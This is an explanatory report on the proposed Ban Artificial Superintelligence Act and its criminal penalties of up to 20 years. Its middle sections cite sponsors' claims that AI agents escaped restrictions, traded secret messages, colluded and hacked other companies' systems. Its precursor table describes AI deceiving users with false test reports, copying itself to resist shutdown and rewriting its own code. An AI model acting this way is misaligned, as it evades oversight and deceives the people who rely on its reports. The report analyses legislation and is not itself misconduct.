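# Criminal Penalties of up to 20 Years in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

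## The bill and its path to Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which roughly means AI systems that outperform people at most mental tasks or could overpower humanity. It would also halt development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. People who broke these restrictions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September.

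The prison term first appeared in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary that Sanders's office published with the announcement. In it, Sanders and Casar wrote that "persons shall be subject to not more than 20 years in prison", and likened this to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Both penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bill's restrictions, so on this wording a failed attempt would be enough.

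The penalties depend on three other parts of the bill. The first would permanently ban any person or company from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The second would immediately pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, an article for the technology news site The Next Web. The third would create that department, a cabinet-level agency that would write the rules, monitor advanced systems and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Developers would have to send the department their plans before starting work and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

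A developer could therefore break the law by building something the bill permanently forbids or by building, during the pause, something the department might later permit.

### From announcement to bill text

On Thursday 3 September, the sponsors had a plan and a summary but had not made a bill public. The press release, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, called the measure "forthcoming legislation". Some coverage mistakenly described it as already introduced, including Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders introduces bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), which reported that Sanders introduced the bill that day.

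Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. Two other House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced an AI bill the same Thursday. Common Dreams reported that their Stop Rogue AI Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency, publish guidelines on safely deploying AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Those guidelines would be voluntary, whereas violating the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar could lead to prison.

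For nearly three weeks, only the summary and the press release were public. During that time, Sanders worked to build support, speaking at a conference on AI legislation in Washington on 15 September and hosting a briefing by AI experts for fellow senators the next day.

The bill text came out on Wednesday 23 September. The sponsors gave it first to the Associated Press, which covered it in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). Sanders's office also posted the text on its website, with a longer section-by-section explanation. That afternoon Roll Call still described the proposal as "as-yet unnumbered". The bill's number, S. 5493, appears in a link to the official text in *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article that the libertarian magazine Reason published on 19 November. The "S."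 marks a Senate bill, and the official file name shows that this is the version introduced in the Senate during the 119th Congress.

The Associated Press and Roll Call named no committee for the bill and no sponsors besides Sanders and Casar. Casar's version would have its own "H.R." number, because a House member cannot introduce a bill in the Senate. These details have not been verified against the legislative record, nor has any committee action up to early December. In mid-November, Reason still described the measure as a bill introduced in September and reported no later vote.

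### How the summary and the bill text differ

Most early coverage relies on the summary, but only the bill text could become law, and that text may still change. GovInfo's *Congressional Bills*, a guide on the federal government's publishing site, describes bills as legislative proposals that go through numerous versions between introduction and final passage. The text of S. 5493 is the earliest of those versions.

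The two documents differ on points that matter to a defendant. The summary defines superintelligence as a system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across a broad range of tasks. By 23 September the word "match" had apparently been dropped, which made the ban narrower on that point. Cappelletti reported a definition covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability, and Stan likewise wrote of systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks.

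In other respects the ban became much wider, or at least more explicit, in the bill text. According to Reason, the text prohibits any system that shows even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six of them. The summary has no such list. In it, Sanders and Casar mention dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown commands, only as things that the new agency would monitor and have removed. The sponsors' documents of 3 September were not quite consistent, because the press release put systems with such capabilities under the ban itself.

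The summary also does not specify which systems count as "advanced" under the pause. Stan found a threshold of 10^25 or more training operations in the section-by-section explanation. An operation is a single arithmetic step, and the total is a common measure of how much computing went into making a model.

The summary covers the penalties in one sentence and does not say what an accused person must have known or intended. Reason reported that the criminal penalties in the bill text cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Cappelletti wrote that violations could bring up to 20 years in prison "in some cases", which suggests that the maximum does not apply to every violation. The exact wording of the penalty clause in S. 5493 has not been checked, so the summary's unqualified "not more than 20 years" should be read with some caution.

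### The incidents the sponsors cited

Sanders and Casar presented the bill as a response to events that summer. In the September press release, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases in which their AI broke into other companies' systems. The office wrote most about OpenAI, saying that more than 1,000 of the company's AI agents had found their own way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around their restrictions. One message read "We should obey collective". According to the office, OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The office also warned that people had recently used AI to create new viruses, and that the same ability could be used to make biological weapons.

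The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described the break-ins as AI "escaping human control" and "violating the law". Criminal penalties apply to people and companies, however, so a court would ask what the responsible staff had intended or known. If nobody at a company meant to attack an outside business, a law that punished only deliberate wrongdoing would hardly apply to the people who ran the system, though a law that also covered recklessness might.

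When the sponsors released the bill text, they said that current models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers". Reason magazine noted that this ability is one of the six precursor characteristics the bill would ban.

The sponsors also complained that AI companies had broken their promises. Meta had said it would "stop development", and OpenAI that it would "halt further development", if their systems advanced beyond the companies' ability to run them safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders argued that none of the three had taken meaningful steps to keep these pledges. The pause would replace these pledges with a legal duty. Casar told reporters that letting companies set voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported.

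### Prospects in Congress

The bill "faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress", Cappelletti wrote on the day of its release, noting that lawmakers had struggled to agree even on much milder AI rules. It would be hard to pass because it needs a majority in the House and usually the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster. It then needs the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

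On 22 September, the day before the bill came out, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Chinese President Xi Jinping was due at the White House that week. One of the main arguments against strict limits is the fear that China would continue while the United States stopped. Sanders answered that the two countries would have to cooperate, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had on nuclear arms.

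The bill has supporters inside the industry it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke in a personal capacity, endorsed it in statements shared with the Associated Press. Some likely allies withheld their support. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

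The bill also has little time left. The two-year term of the 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Sanders and Casar could reintroduce the same text in the next Congress, but it would get a new number and start from the beginning.

In a podcast interview released on 11 November and quoted by Reason, Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which then do the same. Casar said such a bill would be "a really important priority" in the new Congress and might win some Republican votes. Asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The enforcement provisions of S. 5493 could therefore serve as a model for a skinny bill even if S. 5493 does not pass, although the new bill might equally lower the 20-year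 maximum or drop it.

### How a federal bill creates a crime

Federal courts can punish conduct only if Congress has passed a statute making it a crime, as the Supreme Court held in 1812 in *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin*. Nobody can therefore be charged under S. 5493 while it remains a bill.

The law would not apply retroactively either, because the Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was lawful when it took place. A company that had trained a banned model before the law took effect could not be prosecuted for the training, but it could be prosecuted for keeping the model afterwards. According to Reason, the bill forbids people to possess or fund such a system as well as to develop or deploy it, and continued possession would be new conduct.

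A criminal statute prohibits an act, which the verbs just listed define here. Nearly every serious offence also requires a mental state, meaning what the accused intended, knew or disregarded. Lawyers rank mental states by how blameworthy they are. A person acts intentionally when they aim for the forbidden result, and knowingly when they are aware that their conduct is of the forbidden kind. Recklessness, a lower bar, means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, as when someone fires a gun into a house without checking whether anybody is home. When a statute omits the mental state, courts usually presume that Congress meant to require one, so its omission from the summary would not by itself have meant punishment for innocent mistakes.

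The statute also sets the punishment, normally as a maximum, such as "not more than 20 years". The judge chooses a sentence within that limit after weighing the facts of the offence and the defendant's history, and the usual sentence for a federal crime is well below the maximum.

Justice Department prosecutors must first persuade a grand jury that there is enough evidence to bring a felony charge. At trial, they must prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and the jury must be unanimous. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution requires this standard of proof in *In re Winship* (1970). In a civil case, the plaintiff need only show that a claim is more likely true than not.

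To convict an engineer who trained a model that turned out to have one of the six precursor characteristics, prosecutors would have to prove each of three things beyond a reasonable doubt. These are that the engineer developed the system, that the system had the characteristic, and that the engineer at least knew of a serious risk that it would and went ahead without good reason.

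## What conduct would become a crime

S. 5493 would ban superintelligence, ban systems with a precursor characteristic, and pause advanced AI. A developer could violate all three prohibitions with one model. But each has its own test, so a developer could violate the precursor ban with a model far too small for the pause to cover. News reports give only parts of the bill's wording, and details they omit remain unchecked.

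### The ban on superintelligence

In their 3 September summary, Sanders and Casar defined superintelligence in two ways, and a system that met either definition would be illegal. The first covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and execute "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A system could meet this second definition through its abilities alone, without ever having tried to harm anyone.

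The bill text keeps the two definitions but words them differently. It drops "match" and, according to Stan, covers systems that beat people in most domains or tasks instead of "a broad range". It also adds the destruction of humanity alongside its disempowerment, according to the Associated Press story published by ABC News as *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026).

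Roll Call explained that superintelligence usually means something beyond artificial general intelligence. The summary's wording would also have outlawed systems that only match people, which might have included OpenAI's Astra. The bill text drops "match", so artificial general intelligence at the human level would be legal unless it broke one of the other two prohibitions.

Changing "a broad range" of tasks to "most" would narrow the ban further. A model that outperformed people in law, medicine and programming, but not at most other mental work, would probably meet the "broad range" standard but not the "most" standard. This change is less certain than the loss of "match", because "most" is Stan's paraphrase and the other two reports give no proportion. Adding "destruction" probably makes little difference, since a system able to destroy humanity could presumably disempower it too.

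None of the reports mentions whether the bill text still covers systems that someone could easily modify. If it doesn't, a company could train a model to just below the legal limit and leave the last stage of training for later. It is also unclear whose performance sets the standard. The average adult cannot translate Hungarian or read an X-ray, so a system could beat the average adult at most tasks long before it beat the best specialist in each field.

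### The ban on precursor characteristics

The bill also bans systems that are not superintelligent but show any of the six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Roll Call reported that Casar drew reporters' attention to this ban when the bill came out.

Reason and Roll Call together identify five of the six capabilities. The sixth may be the ability to resist being switched off. Sanders and Casar's summary gave two examples of dangerous capabilities, unauthorized cyberattacks and "subverting shutdown commands", and hacking later appeared on the statutory list. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* also quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the bill would outlaw systems with abilities "like subverting shutdown commands". The sixth entry in the table is an inference because that statement predates the bill text. The examples are illustrations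 and do not come from the bill.

| Precursor characteristic | Reported by | Example of a system that might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research and development | Reason | An agent that designs, runs and analyses its own training experiments |
| Getting around restrictions to hack into computers | Reason | A program that finds an unknown flaw in a hospital's network and breaks in |
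| Giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons | Roll Call | A chemistry model that works out how to make a nerve agent |
| Deceiving humans | Roll Call | A coding assistant that reports passing tests it never ran |
| Modifying its own functions | Roll Call | An agent that rewrites its own code while running |
| Resisting shutdown (unconfirmed) | Gizmodo, from an earlier statement | A program that copies itself to another server when its operator tries to stop it |

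In AI safety, "uplift" means help that lets people do more than they could with existing tools, such as a search engine.

Nothing in the reports ties this ban to a model's size or computing power. A small model that a few people had adapted to break into computers would be illegal if it had the listed trait, even if it ran on a single machine and could do nothing else well. The ban also depends on what a system can do rather than on any harm it has done, which is one of Reason's main complaints.

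Some useful systems have a listed trait as a by-product. In 2022 scientists at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company, used a model designed to find safe drugs to search for poisons. In under six hours it generated 40,000 toxic molecules, including the nerve agent VX. Casar told reporters that the bill would leave room for "medical breakthroughs", but a drug-discovery model like this one might fall under the ban on weapons uplift. That would depend on how much help counts as uplift, and the reports do not give a threshold.

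Stan's milder account of the section-by-section explanation describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign, which sounds more like a reason to monitor the system than to outlaw it. The stricter reading is better supported, because Reason quotes the bill text directly and Roll Call also reports a ban. The two readings may also be compatible, since the department could monitor systems for traits that are illegal to build.

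### The pause on advanced AI

The two bans require a judgement about abilities, whereas the pause depends only on the threshold of 10^25 training operations. A common rule of thumb estimates a model's total as six times the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, times the number of tokens, the word fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens:

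6 × 10^11 × 1.7 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25

Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, a type released in 2022, would take about a month to do this much computation at a typical rate of use. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks, but a developer who crosses it takes on extra duties and does not have to stop.

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it, so it is much easier to know in advance whether the pause applies than whether the precursor ban does. The scope of the pause is still partly unclear, because the reports describe a pause on "development" or "work" without specifying whether that includes further training of a finished model or safety research on one. They also do not mention any requirement for companies to switch off advanced systems already in public use. The pause would not cover smaller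 systems, and Casar stressed that the bill would not pause all AI.

Stan reported that after the pause ended, any company building or selling advanced AI would need a charter from the department, in addition to the reviews of individual systems.

### The forbidden acts

Sanders and Casar said only in the summary that nobody may "develop or deploy" superintelligence. According to Reason, the bill text also bans possessing or funding systems with a precursor characteristic, and it bans deploying them "either internally or externally".

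An engineer who trains a model that can break into computers develops a banned system. Someone who further trains a harmless model until it gains that ability probably does too.

A university laboratory that downloads such a model and keeps it on a server possesses it, even if nobody runs it. Federal courts treat people as possessing things they control remotely as well as things they hold, so a copy on a rented server would count too. Someone who only types questions into a chatbot does not control the underlying model and would not normally possess it.

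An investment firm that pays for a startup's training run funds the system. It is less clear whether a customer's monthly subscription also counts as funding. A court would probably hesitate to treat millions of subscribers as criminals, but the reports give no definition of funding that would exclude them.

A company deploys a model externally when it releases the model in an app, and internally when it gives the model to its own staff. AI developers do the latter when they use unreleased models to help build the next ones. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 its AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision. A developer that used a banned model in this way would already be breaking the law by possessing it. The ban on internal deployment would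 matter more for a business such as a bank, whose staff might use a banned model running on the supplier's computers.

Stan describes the ban on superintelligence itself as covering only building and deployment, so the longer list of acts may apply only to the precursor ban. This would make little practical difference, because a system that outperformed people at most mental tasks could almost certainly accelerate AI research. Anyone who possessed or funded it would then violate the precursor ban.

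### Attempts and circumvention

Federal law has no general offence of attempt, so an attempt is a crime only if a statute makes it one. According to the bill's summary, the Act would criminalize attempted violations, with the same maximum penalty as for completed ones.

Courts generally find someone guilty of an attempt only if they intended to commit the crime and took a substantial step towards it. Renting thousands of chips, assembling the data and starting the training run would probably be a substantial step, even if the run failed or the model turned out to be weak, but just talking about a banned model would not. A company that openly aimed to build superintelligence could be guilty of attempting it long before it succeeded, and possibly even if success was out of reach. A careless developer would probably not be guilty of an attempt, because courts usually require intent for attempts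 even where recklessness is enough for the completed crime.

Circumvention means getting around a rule without plainly breaking it. A company might split a large training run into two parts, keep each just under 10^25 operations and merge the results. Arranging one's affairs to stay outside a criminal law is normally legal, but Congress can make it a crime. For example, banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, and federal law makes it a crime to divide a deposit into smaller ones to avoid the report. A ban on circumvention could treat divided training runs the same way.

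Developers might also try to avoid the ban by moving the work abroad. Courts presume that federal statutes apply only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so the Act would probably not cover a foreign laboratory with no American ties. An American company that directed or paid for the work from California would have a much weaker defence, since part of its conduct would take place in the United States.

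Reports on the bill text do not repeat the phrase about attempts and circumvention, and it has not been checked against the bill itself. If the bill omits the phrase, prosecutors could still charge conspiracy. The general federal conspiracy statute applies when people agree to commit a federal crime and at least one of them acts on the agreement, but the maximum sentence is normally five years.

### Which violations carry the 20-year maximum

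The summary applies the 20-year maximum to violations of "the pauses and prohibitions," and the press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders uses the same wording. Someone who trained an ordinary but very large model during the pause could therefore face the same maximum as someone who built a superintelligence.

The summary predates the separate precursor ban, so it doesn't show whether that ban carries the same maximum. Reason's article strongly suggests that violating the ban would at least be a crime, since its main objection is that the bill would criminalize AI already in use that has the listed traits.

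The phrase "in some cases", from the Associated Press story that ABC News carried, is harder to interpret. It directly follows a sentence about the federal approval that advanced systems would need once the pause ended. The phrase could mean that deploying without approval carries a lighter penalty than violating a ban. It could also mean that only individuals go to prison while companies face dissolution, or that few offenders would receive the maximum.

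The sponsors' statements therefore support a 20-year maximum for violating the superintelligence ban or the pause, and the same maximum probably applies to the precursor ban. There is no comparable evidence that it applies to violations of the department's later rules, such as selling a system without a charter or failing to submit plans. The summary does not list prison as a penalty for those violations, and the bill's penalty clause has not been checked on this point.

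### Models that exist when the law takes effect

Under a ban on possession, anyone who already has a banned model would commit a new offence by keeping it. The Supreme Court accepted this reasoning in *Samuels v. McCurdy* (1925), which concerned a Georgia man who had bought alcohol legally before the state made it a crime to possess it. The Court upheld the law because it punished people for keeping alcohol after the ban, not for having bought it.

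Legislators often soften such bans. When Congress banned civilians from owning new machine guns in 1986, it exempted guns that people already lawfully owned. When the Justice Department banned bump stocks, devices that let a rifle fire much faster, it gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. (The Supreme Court struck down that rule in 2024 because bump stocks did not fit the statute's definition of a machine gun.)

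No report on S. 5493 mentions an exemption for existing models or a grace period. Either could be in the bill text, which has not been checked for them. Stan reported that the pause would start immediately but gave no start date for the ban on possession.

The summary assigns the new agency to supervise the destruction of banned systems but sets no deadline for owners. A ban on possession would still force owners to act, because they could comply only by deleting the model, retraining it until the banned trait disappeared, or giving it to someone who could lawfully hold it. Until the agency had staff, there might be nobody to supervise a deletion or confirm that retraining had worked.

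Published models would be harder still to deal with, because once a model's files are on the internet, thousands of people may have copies that the developer cannot recall. Some of them might not know that the law had changed. Ignorance of the law is usually no defence, but the Supreme Court made a narrow exception in *Lambert v. California* (1957). It overturned the conviction of a woman who had failed to register with the Los Angeles police as a convicted felon, because there was no evidence that she knew, or probably knew, of the duty to register. A hobbyist with a forgotten file on an old hard drive might make a similar argument, but a large AI company could not do so credibly.

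### The vagueness objection

The Constitution forbids the government from taking away a person's liberty without due process of law. The Supreme Court has long held that due process requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids, and courts can strike down a law that is too vague. In *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), the Court rejected an Oklahoma law that required some employers to pay the "current rate" of wages in their locality. Wages varied within any area, and the Court objected that "men of common intelligence must necessarily guess at its meaning".

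Vague laws also give too much power to the people who enforce them. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Court struck down a California law requiring people stopped by police to show "credible and reliable" identification, because each officer could decide what that meant. If several AI companies had models that arguably had precursor characteristics, a vague statute would let prosecutors choose which to charge.

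The phrase "could lead to" is an obvious target for a vagueness challenge. Almost any improvement in AI, such as better memory or more efficient learning, could eventually lead to superintelligence. The closest precedent is *Johnson v. United States* (2015), which concerned a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes that posed "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime, estimate how dangerous it was, and decide how much danger was enough. The Supreme Court held that this left too much to guesswork. A jury applying "could lead to" would have to imagine how a trait might develop into superintelligence, which nobody has yet observed, and decide how likely that development had to be for the phrase to apply.

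*Johnson* also contains an answer to this argument. The Court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of most laws that ask a jury to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. Jurors in a case under S. 5493 would examine a real model rather than an imagined one, but they would still have to predict what it might lead to.

Reason separately criticizes the term "recursive self-improvement", which the bill uses once and does not define. People use the term loosely. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in an online note that automating tasks, automating a whole process, making faster progress and recursive self-improvement are four different things. A company whose AI writes most of its code might have achieved only the first. If the bill made recursive self-improvement a crime without saying which of these it meant, a defendant would have a strong case.

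Reason does not specify where the undefined term appears, so it is unclear whether the missing definition matters. If the term is in an introductory passage about the dangers of AI, nobody could go to prison for violating that passage. Prosecutors would instead rely on the listed trait of being able to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. Reason points out that people could argue about "greatly", while "automate" has no qualifier. A court might narrow the trait by reading "process" to require that a system carry out research from start to finish, not just help with some tasks.

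The best reply to the vagueness objection is that the bill lists specific traits. If prosecutors charged someone with building a system that could hack into computers, they might never need to prove that hacking "could lead to" superintelligence. This reply works only if the list is complete, which is unclear from the reports. If the six traits are only examples, prosecutors could add others by relying on "could lead to" alone. Some of the listed traits are also clearer than others. Breaking into computers is fairly easy to recognize, but "deceive humans" might include a program that bluffs at poker.

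Supporters can also point out that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries require expert interpretation, an argument that *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a petition on the civic messaging service Resistbot, attributes to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Federal drug law, for example, bans some substances for being "substantially similar" to listed drugs. The Supreme Court rejected a vagueness challenge to that rule in *McFadden v. United States* (2015) because prosecutors had to prove what the defendant knew, which protected people who made honest mistakes. S. 5493 would offer less protection if, as Reason reports, recklessness is enough for a conviction.

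Courts also prefer narrowing an unclear law to striking it down. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court saved a vague fraud statute by limiting it to bribes and kickbacks. A court could read "could lead to" as covering only traits that create a realistic and fairly direct path to superintelligence. Defendants whose conduct is plainly illegal also usually can't win by arguing that the law is unclear in other cases, as the Court explained in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). A company that deliberately built a system to hack into banks would gain little by arguing that the law is unclear about poker programs.

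The new department could also make the law clearer. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law on selling drug paraphernalia, partly because officials could issue regulations to narrow it. The Court added that businesses can be expected to study the rules and ask officials what they mean. AI developers could ask when they submit their plans, which they would have to do before starting work. The department could also publish tests for each trait, although the reports do not say whether the bill requires it to. These rules would not help anyone charged before the department had written them.

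Narayanan suggests that a closed loop in which AI builds better AI without human involvement is a more important target for regulation, and an easier one, than superintelligence or a computing threshold. Casar's proposed skinny bill would aim at roughly this loop, and Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X in early November. Such a bill would have to define recursive self-improvement, because the term would describe the crime itself.

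## Who could be charged and what they would have to know

In their September summary, Sanders and Casar distinguished "persons", who could go to prison, from "entities", which would face forced dissolution. They did not define either word, and the definitions in S. 5493 have not been checked for this report.

In everyday English, a person is a human being and an entity is an organization, such as a company, a partnership or a university. But under the Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for words in federal statutes, "person" includes companies unless the context suggests otherwise. The context does suggest otherwise in the prison clause, because a company can't be imprisoned. Reason reports that the precursor ban prohibits any "person" from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a listed trait. If "person" meant only human beings there, the ban wouldn't apply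 to AI companies, which the sponsors can hardly have intended. The word therefore probably includes companies in the ban but not in the prison clause.

If a startup's founder trained a banned model, the founder could go to prison and the startup could lose its legal existence. Someone who trained the model without forming a company would face only prison. Prosecutors could charge only the people and organizations behind an AI system, because the system itself is neither a person nor an entity.

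Courts also presume that "person" excludes the government, as the Supreme Court explained in *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Unless S. 5493 overrides that presumption, the ban might not apply to a federal agency that built a banned system. It is less clear whether the agency's private contractors would also be exempt.

### Inside an AI company

The bill's sponsors said in a press release of 23 September, carried by Common Dreams as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* (2026), that the bill is meant to stop AI "oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Chief executives rarely write code, but that would not be a defence. Under general federal law, a person who willfully causes someone else to commit a crime is as guilty as the person who commits it. An executive who ordered a banned training run would therefore be guilty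 of developing the system, and one who approved its release would be guilty of deploying it.

The executive's best protection would be honest ignorance, which is plausible in a company with thousands of staff, but ignorance would not protect an executive who had chosen not to find out. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that drew on criminal law, the Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. An executive who told the safety team to stop sending test results could fall under this rule.

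Board members would risk charges mainly because of how they voted. A director who approved the budget for a training run after reading a briefing that the model would probably be able to automate AI research would have helped to fund and develop that model. Voting against the run would normally protect a director, because belonging to a board that makes a criminal decision is not itself a crime.

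The research lead is probably the easiest person to charge. Leads decide what to train and are among the first to see the test results, so their own messages would contain evidence of what they knew. Their best protection against a charge would be to stop the training run.

An ordinary engineer who writes training code also helps to develop the system. But many engineers work on one small task, such as cleaning data, and may have little idea what the finished model can do. None of the reports mentions an exemption for junior staff. Prosecutors often offer junior employees immunity or lighter charges in return for testimony against their superiors, but they don't have to.

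Developers' staff would find it hard to claim ignorance of at least one listed trait, the ability to greatly accelerate AI research and development. In early November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, Reason reported. If the bill were law, an Anthropic engineer who had read the estimate would know of a serious risk that the company's models were illegal. The sponsors have also said publicly that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". Unless the bill gave companies time to comply, a large part of the technical staff at the leading developers could face prosecution the day it took effect.

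### Investors and cloud providers

Because the precursor ban covers funding, prosecutors could charge investors without showing that they helped with technical work. Obvious targets would be a venture capitalist who had read a startup's training plan before paying for the run, or a philanthropist who knowingly funded the same work with a grant. People who buy shares on a stock exchange are safer because they usually buy from another shareholder, so their money never reaches the company. Someone saving for a pension may not even know which companies the fund owns.

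Cloud providers rent out chips that other companies use to train and run models. Some also sell access to their customers' finished models, and a court could treat that as deployment. A provider that only rented out chips would be harder to charge. It would physically hold the disks storing the model, but it usually wouldn't know what the files contained, and criminal possession normally requires some awareness of what is possessed.

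Prosecutors might instead rely on the federal aiding and abetting law, which applies to every federal crime whether or not the statute creating the crime mentions it. A person who aids a crime faces the same maximum sentence as the main offender. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), which concerned a drug deal where someone fired a gun, the Supreme Court held that an accomplice to the gun offence must have known about the gun early enough to walk away. By the same reasoning, a cloud manager who helped to train a banned model would probably have to know in advance about the banned trait, even though recklessness might be enough to convict the developer.

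Two older Supreme Court cases show how much a supplier can know about a customer's crime without joining it. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court upheld an appeals court's reversal of the conspiracy convictions of people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up at illegal distilleries. Knowing how the buyers would use the goods did not make the sellers part of the buyers' conspiracy. But in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Court upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold thousands of morphine tablets a month to one small-town doctor. The company had encouraged the orders, which were so large that their illegal purpose was plain. A cloud provider that rented out ordinary capacity would resemble the sugar sellers, while one that helped a customer disguise an illegal training run would look more like the drug company.

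### Academics and private users

Academics could be charged with possessing or developing a banned model. This could include safety researchers, some of whom deliberately train small models to deceive people so that they can study how deception arises and test ways to detect it. Deceiving humans is a listed trait, and no report mentions an exemption for research. Congress has included such exemptions in other laws, such as the federal biological weapons law, which allows people to hold dangerous agents for "bona fide research" and other peaceful purposes. An academic who published only a paper about training methods would be much safer, because describing a method is not building a system and the First Amendment protects most scientific writing.

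A private user who downloads a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, also possesses the model. Most users' main protection would be that they didn't know about the banned trait. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), a man was charged with possessing an unregistered machine gun because his rifle could fire automatically. He said it had never done so when he used it. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the feature that brought the rifle under the law, partly because the offence carried up to 10 years in prison. Someone who downloaded a popular writing assistant without knowing that it could also break into computers could make a similar argument.

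*Staples* would help a defendant less if Congress had expressly made recklessness enough, because the Court was supplying a mental state requirement for a statute that named none. A user who read a developer's warning about a model's hacking ability and downloaded the model anyway might well be reckless.

### Conspiracy

Prosecutors often add a conspiracy charge when several people have worked together. Conspirators must have agreed to do what the law forbids, so colleagues who carelessly ignored the same risk would not usually be guilty of conspiracy.

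People who join a conspiracy can be liable for foreseeable crimes that their partners commit to further it. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), which involved two brothers who had conspired to evade taxes on liquor. The Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's convictions for crimes his brother Walter committed, some of them while Daniel was in prison. If three founders agreed to train an illegal model during the pause, one who took no part in the training could still be guilty of it. That founder would face the bill's 20-year maximum on top of the five years for conspiracy.

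### Executives who did not know

Federal courts have occasionally upheld convictions of executives who neither took part in a crime nor knew about it, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. The doctrine began with *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran a company in Buffalo that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label, and some of its shipments were mislabelled or too weak. The jury could not agree about the company but convicted Dotterweich. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, reasoning that Congress had placed the burden on people "standing in responsible relation to a public danger", even if they were otherwise innocent.

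The Court confirmed the doctrine in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, and inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated the problem to subordinates. The Court held that prosecutors had to show only that Park had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed to do so. An executive could avoid conviction by showing that he had been powerless to prevent the violation.

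The punishments in these cases were light. Park paid a $250 fine, and a first offence under the food and drug law normally carries at most a year in prison. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg executives whose company had caused a salmonella outbreak. Judges would be much more reluctant to accept a 20-year maximum for an executive who did not know about the violation.

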